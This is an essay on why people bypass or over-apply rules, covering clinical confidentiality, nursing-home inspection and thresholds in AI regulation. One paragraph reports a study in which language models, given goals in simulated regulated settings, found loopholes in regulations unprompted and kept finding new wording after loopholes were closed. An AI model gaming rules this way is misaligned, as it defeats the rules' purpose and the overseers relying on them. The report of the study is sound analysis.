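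The investigators would have to compare consent forms with participants' own accounts and look for published studies that no board had approved, because they could not rely on what researchers admit. They would also need to follow up with researchers who abandoned a study or called it something else, since a faster process might bring some of these projects back under review.

Such a study is feasible for minor breaches but probably not for major ones. In the American survey, 7% of researchers admitted ignoring a minor rule over three years. If faster review halved that rate, a study would need about 630 researchers with faster review and 630 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change by the usual statistical standards. Detecting a halving of major breaches, which 0.3% admitted, would require about 15,600 in each group.

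Testing whether a rule's level of detail affects evasion would take another experiment. Tucker changed how far nurses had to walk and Werner's team changed how long an appeal would take, but neither compared a detailed rule with a broad one. Researchers could give some ethics boards a list of everything a consent form must contain and tell others only that participants must understand what they are agreeing to. Both versions would have to take applicants about the same time to follow, so that a difference in burden could not explain the results.

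## Whether strict confidentiality rules are bypassed in medicine and mental health care

A strict confidentiality rule can fail because staff bypass it or because they apply it too broadly. For example, an intern with no account on the hospital's record system might borrow a colleague's password. A psychiatric nurse might refuse to talk to a patient's worried mother about psychosis even in general terms, although the law allows it. Such over-application is easy to miss because it looks like careful compliance.

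Clinicians seem to bypass a confidentiality rule mainly when it gets in the way of their own work, and to apply it too strictly when the burden of silence falls on someone else. An intern without a login has to bypass the rule to order a blood test, but a nurse can still finish her shift if she refuses to talk to a patient's mother. Clinicians who are unsure of the law also have a reason to stay silent, because disclosing too much can bring a complaint or a penalty and disclosing too little seldom does. This pattern comes from comparing studies of different professions in different countries, none of which was designed to test it.

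### Borrowed passwords

Israel, like the United States, requires each member of staff to have a separate login. Hassidim, Korach and colleagues asked Israeli medical staff whether a colleague had ever given them a password, in *Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records*. They avoided asking whether people had shared their own, which might have sounded like an accusation. Of the 299 who answered, 220 (74%) had received at least one colleague's login. All 45 residents (doctors in specialist training) had, compared with 38 of the 66 nurses.

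The 74% is a poor estimate for medical staff in general. The researchers emailed the survey to people they worked with and posted it in Facebook groups, where about 2,500 people may have seen it, and people interested in the subject were probably more likely to reply. The question also covered a whole career, so a senior doctor may have been reporting a password borrowed as an intern.

When asked for their reasons, 83% of interns said they had needed the system for their work but had no account, compared with 33% of everyone else. Similarly, 69% of interns and 24% of the others said their account did not allow a task their job required. Only 10% of nurses mentioned a missing account, and 15% mentioned limited permissions.

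Hassidim and colleagues attribute the difference to how hospitals organise work. Israeli medical students can change departments as often as every week, but registering a new user is slow. When a ward is short of staff, senior doctors also give junior doctors tasks that the junior doctors' accounts do not cover. Nurses have a defined list of permitted tasks, so a hospital can match their accounts to their duties, and nurses can pass any other task to a doctor.

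This supports the misfit view. The same security rules apply to interns and nurses, but password borrowing was less common among nurses, whose accounts fitted their work. Still, more than half of the nurses had received a password, so ill-fitting accounts cannot be the whole explanation.

Saving time is another motive. In the interviews for *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, most hospital staff denied sharing their login details, but five members of the support team said it happened. Interviewees blamed a lack of time or of a nearby computer. One physician imagined a busy colleague who gets a telephone call asking whether a patient may have a medicine and replies, "Just fix it, I'm busy". The imagined colleague has a working account and only wants to avoid walking to a computer, so the burden view explains the case better than the misfit view.

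The interviewees doubted that sharing logins was worth the risk. A support team member pointed out that someone without the right knowledge might order a drug the patient is allergic to. Separate logins also let the hospital trace who looked at a record, which helps protect patients from staff who misuse their access. Hassidim and colleagues mention a former employee of a Florida clinic who photographed patients' personal information. *Electronic medical records in low-resource settings* reports that health workers in Ghana feared careless colleagues and students would leak information about HIV, tuberculosis and mental illness.

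Stricter identity checks may not solve the problem. Hassidim and colleagues warn that staff could lend each other smart cards just as they lend passwords, and that fingerprint readers could lead them to return to paper forms. They propose an override that would give a junior doctor full access for a single action and alert a senior doctor or security officer. The junior doctor could then act in an emergency under their own name, but the survey did not test whether this would reduce password sharing.

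### Patient data in messaging apps and chatbots

Clinicians also move patient information out of approved systems. *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research on staff who used WhatsApp, Dropbox and similar services without their employer's approval. They used these services to talk to colleagues and patients and to store or look up patient information. They found the official tools unsatisfactory and slow to arrive, and they already knew how to use the unofficial ones. Some also felt pressure from their peers to use the unofficial ones.

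AI chatbots have since become another unapproved place for clinicians to put patient information. Several surveys from 2025 and 2026 estimate how many clinicians use such tools. Wolters Kluwer (2026) commissioned one of American health professionals, and Black Book Market Research's *Hidden Work and Shadow AI Are Driving Health System AI Pilots* reports another. *General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) and Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?* surveyed family doctors (GPs) in Britain. *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* (Bagla, Hanna and colleagues) surveyed doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants at one hospital in Atlanta.

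| Survey | Who replied | Who ran or paid for it | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolters Kluwer | 518 American health professionals, half of them administrators | Wolters Kluwer | Nearly 20% had used an unapproved AI tool |
| Black Book Market Research | 136 front-line American staff, plus 92 leaders | Black Book, a market-research firm | 58% of front-line staff had used a general AI tool for work in the past month |
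| Nuffield Trust | 2,108 British GPs | Nuffield Trust and the Royal College of GPs, with some money from the company Optum UK | 15% used tools they had obtained themselves |
| Blease and colleagues | 1,005 British GPs | University researchers | 25% had used generative AI in clinical practice |
| Bagla and colleagues | 54 clinicians at one American hospital | Doctors at the hospital | 67% used AI, without the hospital's endorsement |

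The percentages differ partly because the surveys count different things. A GP who obtains a tool independently may be allowed to use it, and a nurse who asks a chatbot to improve an email about the staff rota discloses no patient information. In Atlanta, 28 of the 36 users chose OpenEvidence, a tool made for clinicians, and only four used ChatGPT. The commercial surveys also warrant some caution. Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools* reports that Wolters Kluwer offers its own AI tools for healthcare, so the company stands to gain if hospitals worry about unapproved ones.

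Black Book's survey provides the most direct evidence on confidentiality. Among front-line staff who used general AI tools, 17% said they sometimes or often included information that identified a patient, and another 27% said they rarely did but that it might slip in. This group was small. If it consisted of the 58% who had used such a tool in the past month, it had about 79 people, and 17% is about 13 of them.

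Records of what doctors typed, however, contain few identifying details. *Physician Use of Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 106,942 queries from 989 physicians, mostly in China, who had free access to ChatGPT and similar models through a company's website in 2023 and 2024. Software found names, locations, email addresses or other identifying details in only 2.68% of the queries. This figure overstates the risk to patients, because the details need not be a patient's. A person's name appeared in 958 queries but a medical number in only 13, and about 60% of all queries concerned medical research, compared with 12% for clinical practice.

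The two results are compatible because Black Book counted people and Qiu and colleagues counted queries. The Chinese physicians sent an average of 108 queries each, so at a rate of 2.68%, about three queries per physician contained identifying details. The physicians had also agreed to let the company collect their data, which may have made them more careful than someone using a private account.

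Leaving out names does not always keep a patient anonymous. *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations* describes clinicians who omit names and record numbers but reveal more about the patient with each question. If a clinician gives a chatbot a patient's age, then a rare diagnosis, then the date of an operation, the combined details may fit only one person in the region. The clinician may believe that the conversation was anonymous, so this kind of breach involves neither resentment nor a calculation about getting caught.

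Petersson and colleagues asked 357 Swedish physicians who already used AI at work how they used it. One had entered a patient's history and test results into ChatGPT, without identifying details, to get possible diagnoses. Another had used it to turn complicated radiology reports into letters patients could understand. The researchers interpret such use as a response to gaps in the hospitals' own systems, which fits the misfit view. But they also note that physicians benefit immediately while oversight is limited and accountability is diffuse, which is consistent with the deterrence view. Some physicians were simply curious about the technology, a motive that none of the three views covers.

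The deterrence view probably explains more about chatbot use in general than about interns' passwords, because a doctor without a chatbot can still write the letter, only more slowly, while an intern without an account cannot do the job. Half of Wolters Kluwer's respondents cited faster work as a reason for using unapproved tools, and 71% of the British GPs who used generative AI said it reduced their workload. Enforcement is also often weak. Only 24% of the leaders in Black Book's survey said their organisation had a clear, documented and enforced policy on public chatbots.

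Only 3% of the British GPs said their employer had prohibited generative AI, so many had no ban to bypass. Those 35 GPs were more likely to use it than GPs whose employer had not banned it. Bans may provoke defiance, but an employer may also ban a tool because its doctors already use it, and doctors who use a tool are more likely to know the policy on it. GPs whose employers encouraged AI also used it more.

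An approved alternative may work better than a ban. Black Book found that staff were 30% less likely to use general AI tools every week in organisations with mature AI governance, meaning clear accountability and monitoring. The survey cannot show whether this was because staff had better tools, expected someone to notice, or worked in organisations that differed in other ways.

### Addiction records and notes outside the shared record

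Confidentiality rules can also keep useful information from other clinicians. The strict consent rule for American addiction treatment records, 42 CFR Part 2, was hard to combine with electronic records, which are useful because everyone treating a patient can read the same file. An addiction programme that joined a shared system needed a way to hide its notes from clinicians the patient had not authorised.

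Chiauzzi, Clayton and Huh-Yoo (2020), in *Videoconferencing-Based Telemental Health*, write that most electronic record systems have no restricted section for detailed confidential notes, and that Part 2 unintentionally made integrated care difficult. This is an opinion article and does not measure the effect. But if a programme leaves its notes out of the shared file, a surgeon may prescribe an opioid painkiller without knowing that the patient is recovering from opioid addiction.

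Similarly, a therapist who doesn't trust the shared record can write "discussed family problems" and leave out the rest, or keep the details in a separate file. Neither is necessarily a breach, since HIPAA, the general American privacy law, gives extra protection to psychotherapy notes that a therapist keeps apart from the main record. A thin note may protect a patient from curious staff, but it may also leave an emergency doctor without a warning about suicide risk. The misfit view explains this choice best when the therapist would write a full note if the system could restrict who read it.

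The 2024 amendment to Part 2 removed some of these difficulties by letting patients consent to future sharing with a single signature. According to Fenwick's *February 2026 Deadline HIPAA Covered Entities Handling Substance Use Disorder Records*, the amendment brings Part 2 closer to HIPAA and permits more disclosures, but keeps stronger protection for addiction records. Without that protection, some patients might avoid treatment.

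Enforcement became stricter on 16 February 2026, the deadline for programmes to comply. The health department's Office for Civil Rights took over enforcement and can now impose civil fines (American Society of Addiction Medicine, 2026). Healthcare Innovation's *HHS Announces Civil Enforcement Program for Substance Use Disorder Records* (2026) reports that this is the first time the government has used civil enforcement to protect these records.

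A fall in breaches after February 2026 would therefore not show whether the lighter burden or the threat of fines had caused it. The two changes may also have opposite effects on over-application. Simpler consent makes it easier to share a record, but the threat of fines gives a clinic more reason to withhold one when it is unsure whether disclosure is lawful.

### Silence towards families

The best evidence that staff apply confidentiality rules too broadly comes from Norway. *The duty of confidentiality during family involvement* (Hansson, Romøren and colleagues, 2022) draws on 21 focus groups with 75 staff at community mental health centres that treated people with psychotic disorders. The centres were taking part in a trial of guidelines on family involvement, which can help both patients and relatives. Norwegian law generally forbids staff to give relatives personal information about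 a competent adult without the patient's consent, but staff may still listen to relatives, support them and explain psychosis in general terms.

Many staff had treated the duty of confidentiality as if it forbade all of this. "People are very afraid of doing anything wrong," one said. The same group complained that ten professionals would give ten different answers about what they could say. Some admitted using the duty as an excuse to get out of demanding situations, and one participant thought relatives could come to feel that the duty existed to let professionals "avoid doing a job".

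Staff also accepted patients' refusals of family involvement too quickly. Some patients refused because they did not want to burden their parents, but the parents suffered from being shut out. Others feared that staff would tell their relatives how much hashish they smoked. Hansson and colleagues argue that staff who accept a refusal without explaining what family involvement means can undermine the autonomy they are trying to protect, because the patient has not made an informed choice.

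Staff in the same clinics did bypass confidentiality rules. One clinician described cases where a patient refused all contact, the relatives were extremely worried with good reason, and staff told the relatives anyway. The threshold for doing so was high. The misfit view applies here because the clinicians thought obeying the rule would do more harm than breaking it.

During the trial, most members of the teams responsible for the new guidelines took a four-day course on working with families. They were also trained in the law, ethics and practice of confidentiality. With practice, they came to distinguish general information from personal information, began asking patients why they objected, and agreed with each patient on what relatives would hear. A patient worried about the hashish could let staff discuss treatment with relatives but keep the drug use private. In such cases the rule helped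 both sides, because staff could promise to keep a secret, which made the patient more willing to involve the family.

Staff also wanted a standard procedure, such as a question about relatives on the form for a patient's first visit. One thought patients would agree more readily to something they knew was routine. Additional procedure can therefore make a rule easier to follow, if it sets out what people may do as well as what they may not.

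The deterrence view explains much of the original silence. Staff feared punishment for a wrongful disclosure, while saying nothing mostly hurt the family. But the training changed what staff believed the law prohibited and left the penalties as they were, which suggests that much of the problem was a misunderstanding. For staff who used the duty as an excuse, the motive was closer to convenience, since talking to a distressed relative takes time and skill.

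Hansson and colleagues relied on what staff said about their own practice and did not interview patients or relatives. Most participants belonged to the teams introducing the guidelines, and many of the researchers had worked on the trial, so both groups had reason to hope it had succeeded. The researchers held focus groups only at the centres that received the training, so they could not compare those staff with staff elsewhere.

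Training could not remove every difficulty. If a mother telephones to ask about her adult son and he has not consented, staff are not allowed even to confirm that he is all right and in their care. The law treats that confirmation like the disclosure of his whole record. Hansson and colleagues recommend a small change to let staff share minimal information in some such cases. This part of the rule does fit the work badly, although an exception would have to exclude relatives the patient has good reason to hide from.

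### When the law requires disclosure

Some laws require clinicians to reveal what patients would rather keep private. In Switzerland, a court can order treatment for an offender whose crime is connected with a severe mental disorder. The therapist must report to the authorities at least once a year on the patient's mental health and progress, and the patient's release depends partly on that progress. A therapist can bypass this rule by saying too little, or over-apply it by revealing more than the authorities need.

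In *Forensic mental health professionals' perceptions of their dual loyalty conflict*, Merkt, Haesen and colleagues (2021) cite research in which clinicians working with prisoners ranged from abandoning confidentiality completely to sharing almost nothing. Earlier writers also described a divide within Switzerland, where French-speaking clinicians felt bound only to the patient and German-speaking clinicians felt closer to the justice system. If they were right, professional loyalty affects how clinicians respond to a disclosure rule even under the same criminal code.

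Merkt and colleagues interviewed 31 professionals and analysed 29 of the interviews. The clinicians differed more in their opinions than in their accounts of their practice. They stressed telling patients from the start what they would pass on. This lets patients decide what to say, but it may also lead them to hide thoughts the therapist needs to hear. More than half of the professionals invited had declined to take part, and someone who routinely withheld information from the authorities would have had good reason to decline. Merkt and colleagues recommend guidelines on how much detail to disclose, which would help clinicians who are unsure what a report requires but would do less to change the conduct of those who think reporting betrays the patient.

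Duties to report suspected child abuse reverse the usual incentives, because the law penalises silence. A doctor who fears the penalty may report on a weak suspicion, which is another form of over-application. A doctor who stays silent runs little risk, since often nobody else knows what she suspected. She may stay silent to avoid the paperwork, or because she believes a report would drive the family away from treatment without making the child safer. Only the second motive is consistent with the misfit view, and even then she may be wrong about the danger to the child.

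A duty to warn could also defeat its own purpose. In 1976 the Supreme Court of California held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten, and many other states adopted some version of this duty. A warning may save the person threatened. But some patients may conceal violent thoughts or avoid treatment if they expect therapists to pass on what they say, and therapists may turn away patients who seem dangerous.

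Researchers can look for such an effect by comparing homicide rates before and after states adopt a duty to warn, with other states as a control. The comparison can mislead if legislators act after a notorious killing, when violence may already be rising for other reasons. States also differ in whether they require a warning or only permit one. Because therapists' patients commit only some homicides, even a large effect on patients could be hard to see in a state's total. A rise in that total also would not show whether patients had stayed silent or therapists had refused to treat them.

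## Whether detailed rules are easier to evade than broad ones

A precise rule is harder to evade than a broad one, because an inspector can easily tell whether someone has broken it, but it is easier to avoid legally, because everyone knows exactly where it stops. A broad standard leaves a firm unsure whether a redesign has put it outside the law's scope, but it also gives the firm room to argue that whatever it already does is good enough.

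### What a precise rule gets wrong

A legislator who writes a precise rule has to replace what matters with something easy to check. In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), Diver illustrates this with three rules for when an airline pilot must retire. The first bars anyone who has turned sixty, which was the American rule at the time. The second bars any pilot who "poses an unreasonable risk of an accident". The third is a set of tables listing every disqualifying combination of age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements.

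Anyone can apply the age limit, but it grounds many pilots who could fly safely for years and may let some younger pilots keep flying when they should stop. The ban on unreasonable risk fits the rule's purpose, but two doctors could disagree about the same pilot. The tables might sort pilots accurately, but they would be hard to use. Diver argues that a rule-writer can seldom improve one of these qualities without sacrificing another. An exemption for "reasonably healthy" pilots would make the age limit fairer but vaguer. An exemption for pilots who can press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes would be clear, but those abilities have little to do with flying.

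Regulators sometimes accept such errors knowingly. ACUS, a federal body that studies how agencies make rules, explains that the aviation regulator knew the age limit would ground fit pilots. No test at the time was good enough to judge each pilot individually, and the regulator apparently thought that replacing some healthy pilots would be a smaller loss to society than an accident.

Precision can also deter evasion. Diver expects pilots to comply more readily with the age limit than with the ban on unreasonable risk, because a breach of the age limit is so easy to prove. In the deterrence model, precision raises the chance of getting caught. Diver therefore favours clear rules for offences that are easy to hide, such as unsafe transport of hazardous chemicals. But if legislators keep adding detail, compliance may eventually fall because people can no longer find or understand the provision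 that applies to them.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) separates the question of when a law's content is settled from the question of how complex the law is. Legislators settle what a rule requires before people act, but leave a court or regulator to settle what a standard requires afterwards. Either can be simple or complex. The age limit is a simple rule and the medical tables are a complex one, while a judge applying the ban on unreasonable risk, which is a standard, could consider one fact about a pilot or fifty. Timing probably matters more than complexity for avoidance, because a firm can plan around even a very simple line if it knows in advance where the line is.

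Doreen McBarnet, a scholar of law and business, uses the term "creative compliance" for meeting the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. It is a form of avoision. Suppose the law requires a company to report the debts of every subsidiary, defined as a firm in which it owns more than half the shares. The company moves its debts to a new firm in which it owns exactly half. Its accounts now look healthy, and its auditor cannot point to a breach. If legislators lower the limit to 40%, the next company will buy 39%. In *Financial Engineering or Legal Engineering?*, McBarnet (2010) examines the part lawyers' work played in the banking crisis.

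The pilots' age limit and this accounting rule are both precise, but the age limit is much harder to get around. A company can change its shareholding and still bear the risk of the debts, whereas pilots cannot change their date of birth. How easily people can game a rule therefore depends largely on whether they can change what it measures without changing what it is meant to control.

### A thousand rules and thirty-one standards

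Nursing-home inspection offers the best field comparison of detailed rules and broad standards. In 1987 Australia adopted 31 standards, most of them very general. One requires staff to respect residents' dignity, and another calls for a homelike environment. American inspectors had to check more than 500 federal standards by 1986. Reforms that year cut the number to 357, but a 1987 statute added many more. When state rules were included, most inspectors had over a thousand standards to check.

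Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, compare how consistently different inspectors rated the same nursing home in Australia and in the United States. They had expected the Australian standards to be unreliable, and were embarrassed by them when they talked to American regulators. To test the standards' reliability, they had an experienced nurse inspect each of about 50 homes in two Australian states at the same time as the official team, without discussing the standards with it. The nurse and the team each rated every standard as met, needing action or needing urgent action.

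The nurse's total scores agreed closely with the teams', with a reliability of 0.93, where 1 is complete agreement, rising to 0.96 after the two sides compared notes. Even on the homelike environment, they gave the same rating in 88% of homes before comparing notes. The American figures come from earlier studies in which two teams inspected the same homes.

| Place | Homes | What the figure measures | Result |
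|---|---|---|---|
| Two Australian states | About 50 | Reliability of total scores | 0.93 |
| Wisconsin | 20 | Share of all cited breaches that both teams cited | 8% |
| Tennessee | 21 | Share of the official team's citations that a second team repeated | 25% |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | Share of all cited breaches that both teams cited | 58% |

The Australian and American figures are not directly comparable, because overlap between citations is a much stricter measure of agreement. Suppose two teams check 500 rules and each cites ten breaches, four of them the same. They agree on 488 of the 500 rules, or almost 98%, but only four of the 16 breaches appear on both lists, an overlap of 25%. The timing also differed. In Wisconsin the second team arrived a month after the first on average, and in Tennessee a day after. The best American result came from the study in which both teams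 were in the home together, as they were in Australia.

These differences probably exaggerate the contrast but don't explain all of it. The Australian raters agreed about failures as often as they agreed about successes, so their high score did not come just from passing nearly everything. There is also evidence from the United States, where researchers in Wisconsin gave pairs of professionals only 11 criteria for judging a home. The reliability was 0.78, but the results had little relation to the number of breaches government inspectors had cited.

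Braithwaite and Braithwaite, who observed 59 inspections in Australia and 44 in the United States, explain how more rules can produce less consistency. Nobody can keep a thousand rules in mind. One inspector in the Midwest said that colleagues used about 10% of the state rules repeatedly and never used most of the others. American teams typically decided that something was wrong and then looked for a rule to cite. One problem could become one breach, three or none, depending on how hard they looked. They marked the remaining rules as met without discussing them. An Australian team could discuss the evidence for each of its 31 standards. The long American list was meant to limit inspectors' discretion, but in practice it let them choose how severely to treat a home.

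American inspectors had workarounds too. Until 1990 they had to choose a random sample of residents to examine. An inspector who met a neglected resident outside the sample sometimes added that person, for instance by deliberately miscounting when she was supposed to take every fifth name from a list. This served the inspection's purpose better than the prescribed method did, as the misfit view would predict. Other inspectors added a resident with several medical problems so they would have fewer people to examine, which fits the burden view.

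The evidence on evasion by homes comes from interviews and observation, not from the reliability figures. Administrators told Braithwaite and Braithwaite that they liked detailed inspection procedures because they could prepare for them. "You can achieve paper compliance without real compliance," one said. If inspectors counted how many residents attended activities, staff would wheel in sleeping residents to raise the number. In Australia, where inspectors had no fixed procedure and asked residents what they thought of the food, managers found it harder to prepare for inspections.

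Consistent ratings can still be wrong. The Australian visits reliably found obvious problems and missed deeper ones. American inspectors had to watch staff give out medicines, and they often found error rates of 10% or more. Australian inspectors did not look for these errors. Both teams inspecting an Australian home could also accept its account of how it handled residents' money when a full audit would have revealed theft.

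Government, industry, unions and consumer groups had negotiated the broad standards together, and 93% of the directors of nursing had attended a course on what they meant. A vague standard might produce much less agreement without this shared understanding. The early success also didn't guarantee good care later. Sheehy (2019), in *Bupa’s nursing home scandal is more evidence of a deep crisis*, reports that inspectors found 45 of the 72 Australian homes run by the company Bupa failing health and safety standards. Australia had changed its inspection system by then, so this is weak evidence about the 31 standards themselves.

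### Compute thresholds and chip limits

Laws on frontier AI also rely on something easy to check, the amount of computation used to train a model, because legislators want to regulate the most dangerous models but cannot measure danger directly. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) lists the main thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, which brings the heaviest duties, if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶.

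A developer can estimate in advance which side of the line a model will fall on:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to run the model and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 10% under the EU threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens takes 1.02 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. The developer could avoid the presumption by leaving out 12% of the data, and the model would probably be almost as capable and dangerous.

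Reducing training to get under a threshold is of little use at the frontier. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so its developer would have to cut the training by more than 90% to get under the EU threshold, and would lose the capability it hopes to sell. The EU AI Act also leaves some room for judgement. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent to those of models above it, and a company whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk.

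More seriously, training compute may become a worse measure of danger. O'Keefe and Frazier point out that reasoning models, which do more computation when they answer a question, have complicated the relation between training compute and capability. Computing also keeps getting cheaper. When legislators and officials first proposed the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 2023, that much training cost about $100 million, so only a wealthy company could reach it. As the price falls, the same threshold covers smaller firms. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would therefore have applied to models that exceeded both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs.

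Nvidia twice responded to American limits on chip exports by offering China a chip that fell below them. In 2022 the government restricted sales to China of AI chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 could exchange 600 gigabytes a second, which put it over the limit. The company then offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged only 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 the government closed this gap by dropping the data-speed test and restricting chips by processing power alone. Nvidia then offered the H20, which had far less processing power but fast memory that made it useful for running finished models. In 2025 the government began requiring a licence for the H20 too.

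Selling a chip just below a limit does not always defeat the rule, since the limit also defines what manufacturers may sell. The A800 came close to defeating the rule because it kept most of what made the A100 useful for training AI. The H20 is harder to judge because it was much worse for training, so the rule had achieved part of its purpose, but by 2025 running AI models had become more important than it was when officials wrote the limits.

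Such cases have led to the stronger claim that firms can always game guidance they receive in advance, however well legislators draft it. AI may make this easier, because finding a loophole used to require expensive lawyers. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Wei Liu and colleagues gave language models goals to pursue in simulated settings governed by real past regulations. The models rediscovered 61% of the known loopholes without being told to look for any. When the researchers closed a loophole, the models found wording that the new version did not cover.

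The experiment used a fairly small model, so today's best models could probably do better. But the training data may have included some of the historical loopholes, and in a simulation no judge can reject a clever argument. Even if firms can always game a rule, that doesn't show how much they gain by doing so, and a rule they partly avoid can still reduce harm. Nvidia had to redesign its chips twice, and the H20 gave Chinese developers less processing power than they would otherwise have had.

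Tax authorities have long faced the same problem, and many countries combine precise rules with a general anti-avoidance rule. Ordinary taxpayers can work out what they owe from the precise rules. The general rule lets a court cancel the tax benefit of an arrangement made mainly to avoid tax, even if it broke no specific provision. A similar rule for AI might let a regulator apply the law to a model whose developer stopped training just below a threshold to avoid being covered. The regulator would need evidence of why training stopped, since developers also stop when they run out of money or good data.

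### How people exploit a broad standard

If a law requires only that an AI system be "safe", a developer has no numerical threshold to stay under, but it has to decide what "safe" means and will probably choose a meaning that its current product satisfies. A regulator who disagrees has to show that the developer's tests were inadequate, which takes expertise and access to the model. Checking whether training exceeded 10²⁵ operations is much simpler.

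People can also appeal to a law's purpose to excuse breaking it. *Creative Non-compliance* (Meers, Halliday and Tomlinson, 2023) drew on interviews and focus groups with people in Britain during the Covid-19 lockdown of 2020. Some had broken the restrictions but thought they had respected the spirit of the law. They worked out what a restriction was for and judged their behaviour by that aim. A person might reason that the rules were meant to stop the virus spreading, and that a careful visit to a friend would not spread it. That may be true, but someone who wants company has a reason to underestimate the risk. Under a standard that stated only the aim, the same visit might not count as a breach.

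A standard can also give firms a reason to adopt safeguards slowly. If a regulator will decide what is "reasonable" after seeing what firms have done, a firm that quickly adopts a cheap and effective safeguard shows that the regulator could ask for more. A firm that moves slowly and complains about the cost may get an easier requirement. If a rule is fixed in advance, firms can't influence it this way, although they can still lobby before legislators adopt it.

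There is little systematic evidence on which approach works better. A UK government research paper on rules and goals in regulation found limited empirical work comparing them, and noted that regulators rarely use a pure form of either. They often set a broad goal, add optional guidance, and promise to treat firms that follow the guidance as compliant. The EU has done much the same for general-purpose AI, with broad duties in the AI Act and a detailed voluntary Code.

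### Starting with principles and adding rules

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues apply this debate to frontier AI in *From Principles to Rules* (2024). They use "principle" to mean a broad standard, such as "AI systems should be safe and secure". A rule might require developers to test a model for dangerous capabilities by a particular method. Rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they can quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better to new knowledge but cost more to enforce.

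Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments start mainly with principles, have regulators and outside experts closely oversee how developers apply them, and urgently build up the regulators' own expertise. Some requirements could be rules from the start, and more should become rules over time. The proposal assumes that the risks are changing and poorly understood, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are in the best position to improve them. It also assumes that regulators know too little to write detailed rules but enough to judge whether a company's practices are adequate. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that someone who rejects these assumptions might prefer more rules at the outset.

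Oversight is essential to the proposal, which also assumes that developers' interests differ from the public's. Under a principle without close oversight, a company with a commercial reason to release a model would decide for itself whether the release was safe. A regulator with limited expertise may also be unable to judge a company's practices. Judging a plan is usually easier than writing one, but a company could omit test results that would reveal a weakness, and an official who does not know which tests to expect may not notice.

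Regulators may also find it hard to stop adding rules once they have begun. Braithwaite and Braithwaite report that almost everyone involved in American nursing homes wanted more detailed standards. Owners complained that inspectors applied vague standards inconsistently, consumer groups thought such standards were unenforceable, and legislators distrusted the inspectors. Each time, officials split a broad standard into narrower ones. AI developers and safety advocates could put similar pressure on a regulator, also for opposite reasons. As a safeguard, the regulator could give each detailed rule an expiry date, so that somebody has to justify keeping it. A rule that required a particular safety test would then lapse if developers had learned to train models to pass the test without becoming safer.

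### Regulating the company or making it pay for harm

Governments can make thresholds for models matter less by regulating the company instead. O'Keefe and Frazier mention proposals to cover any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research or computing. A company that spends billions could not escape such a law by training one model on slightly less data. The law could also cover risks from models that it uses internally and never sells.

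A developer could avoid a threshold that applies to companies by dividing its work among several firms, each below the limit. If the law counts subsidiaries in which the developer owns at least half the shares, the developer might hold 49.9% of each. California partly anticipated this by counting affiliated companies' revenue toward its $500 million threshold. But revenue is a poor measure of the danger posed by a well-funded company that has no product yet. Such a company could train a very capable model and escape the heaviest duties without restructuring to avoid them.

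Liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes, goes further because it need not specify any safety measures. O'Keefe and Frazier explain that this encourages firms to find the most effective way to prevent harm. A company gains nothing by complying only on paper if it still has to pay when its model hurts someone. But if the company is liable only for carelessness, a court has to decide what reasonable care would have been, so the law again depends on a broad standard.

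Liability works less well for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so a safeguard that removed the risk would be worth up to that much. But if the company is worth $100 billion, its own expected loss is only $100 million, and a company that cared only about money would refuse to pay $200 million for the safeguard. Compulsory insurance could help, but insurers may be unwilling to cover a loss of that size. Victims may also be unable to prove which company's model contributed to an attack.

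### Automated compliance

Another proposal is to use AI to lower the burden of compliance. Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, predicts that the cost of compliance work will fall close to zero because language models can read regulations, summarise data and write the required reports. Ohm reviews the EU's AI Act and argues that AI could at least partly automate each of its supposedly burdensome obligations. If so, even a long and detailed law could be cheap to follow, and on the burden view, people would evade it less.

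Ohm excludes the cost of changing one's conduct. A ban on face recognition might require little paperwork, but the police would still have to find another way to identify suspects. This exclusion matters a great deal for frontier developers, because their largest cost may be delaying a profitable model or losing a feature, and cheaper reporting reduces neither. O'Keefe and Frazier describe a law that makes developers wait six months before releasing a model's weights (the numbers needed to run it), a delay that automation would not shorten.

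O'Keefe and Frazier expect more of the cost to remain than Ohm does, and they worry about the period before the tools are ready. They propose an "automatability trigger", a clause that delays a law until AI can do much of the compliance work cheaply. In their example, a law would restrict exports of models that make it much easier to engineer a pathogen. It would take effect only after an official found that an automated test could identify such models for no more than $10,000 each, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1%. A small company could then comply without hiring a team of biologists. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge the danger that models capable of helping with a pathogen could arrive before the test does.

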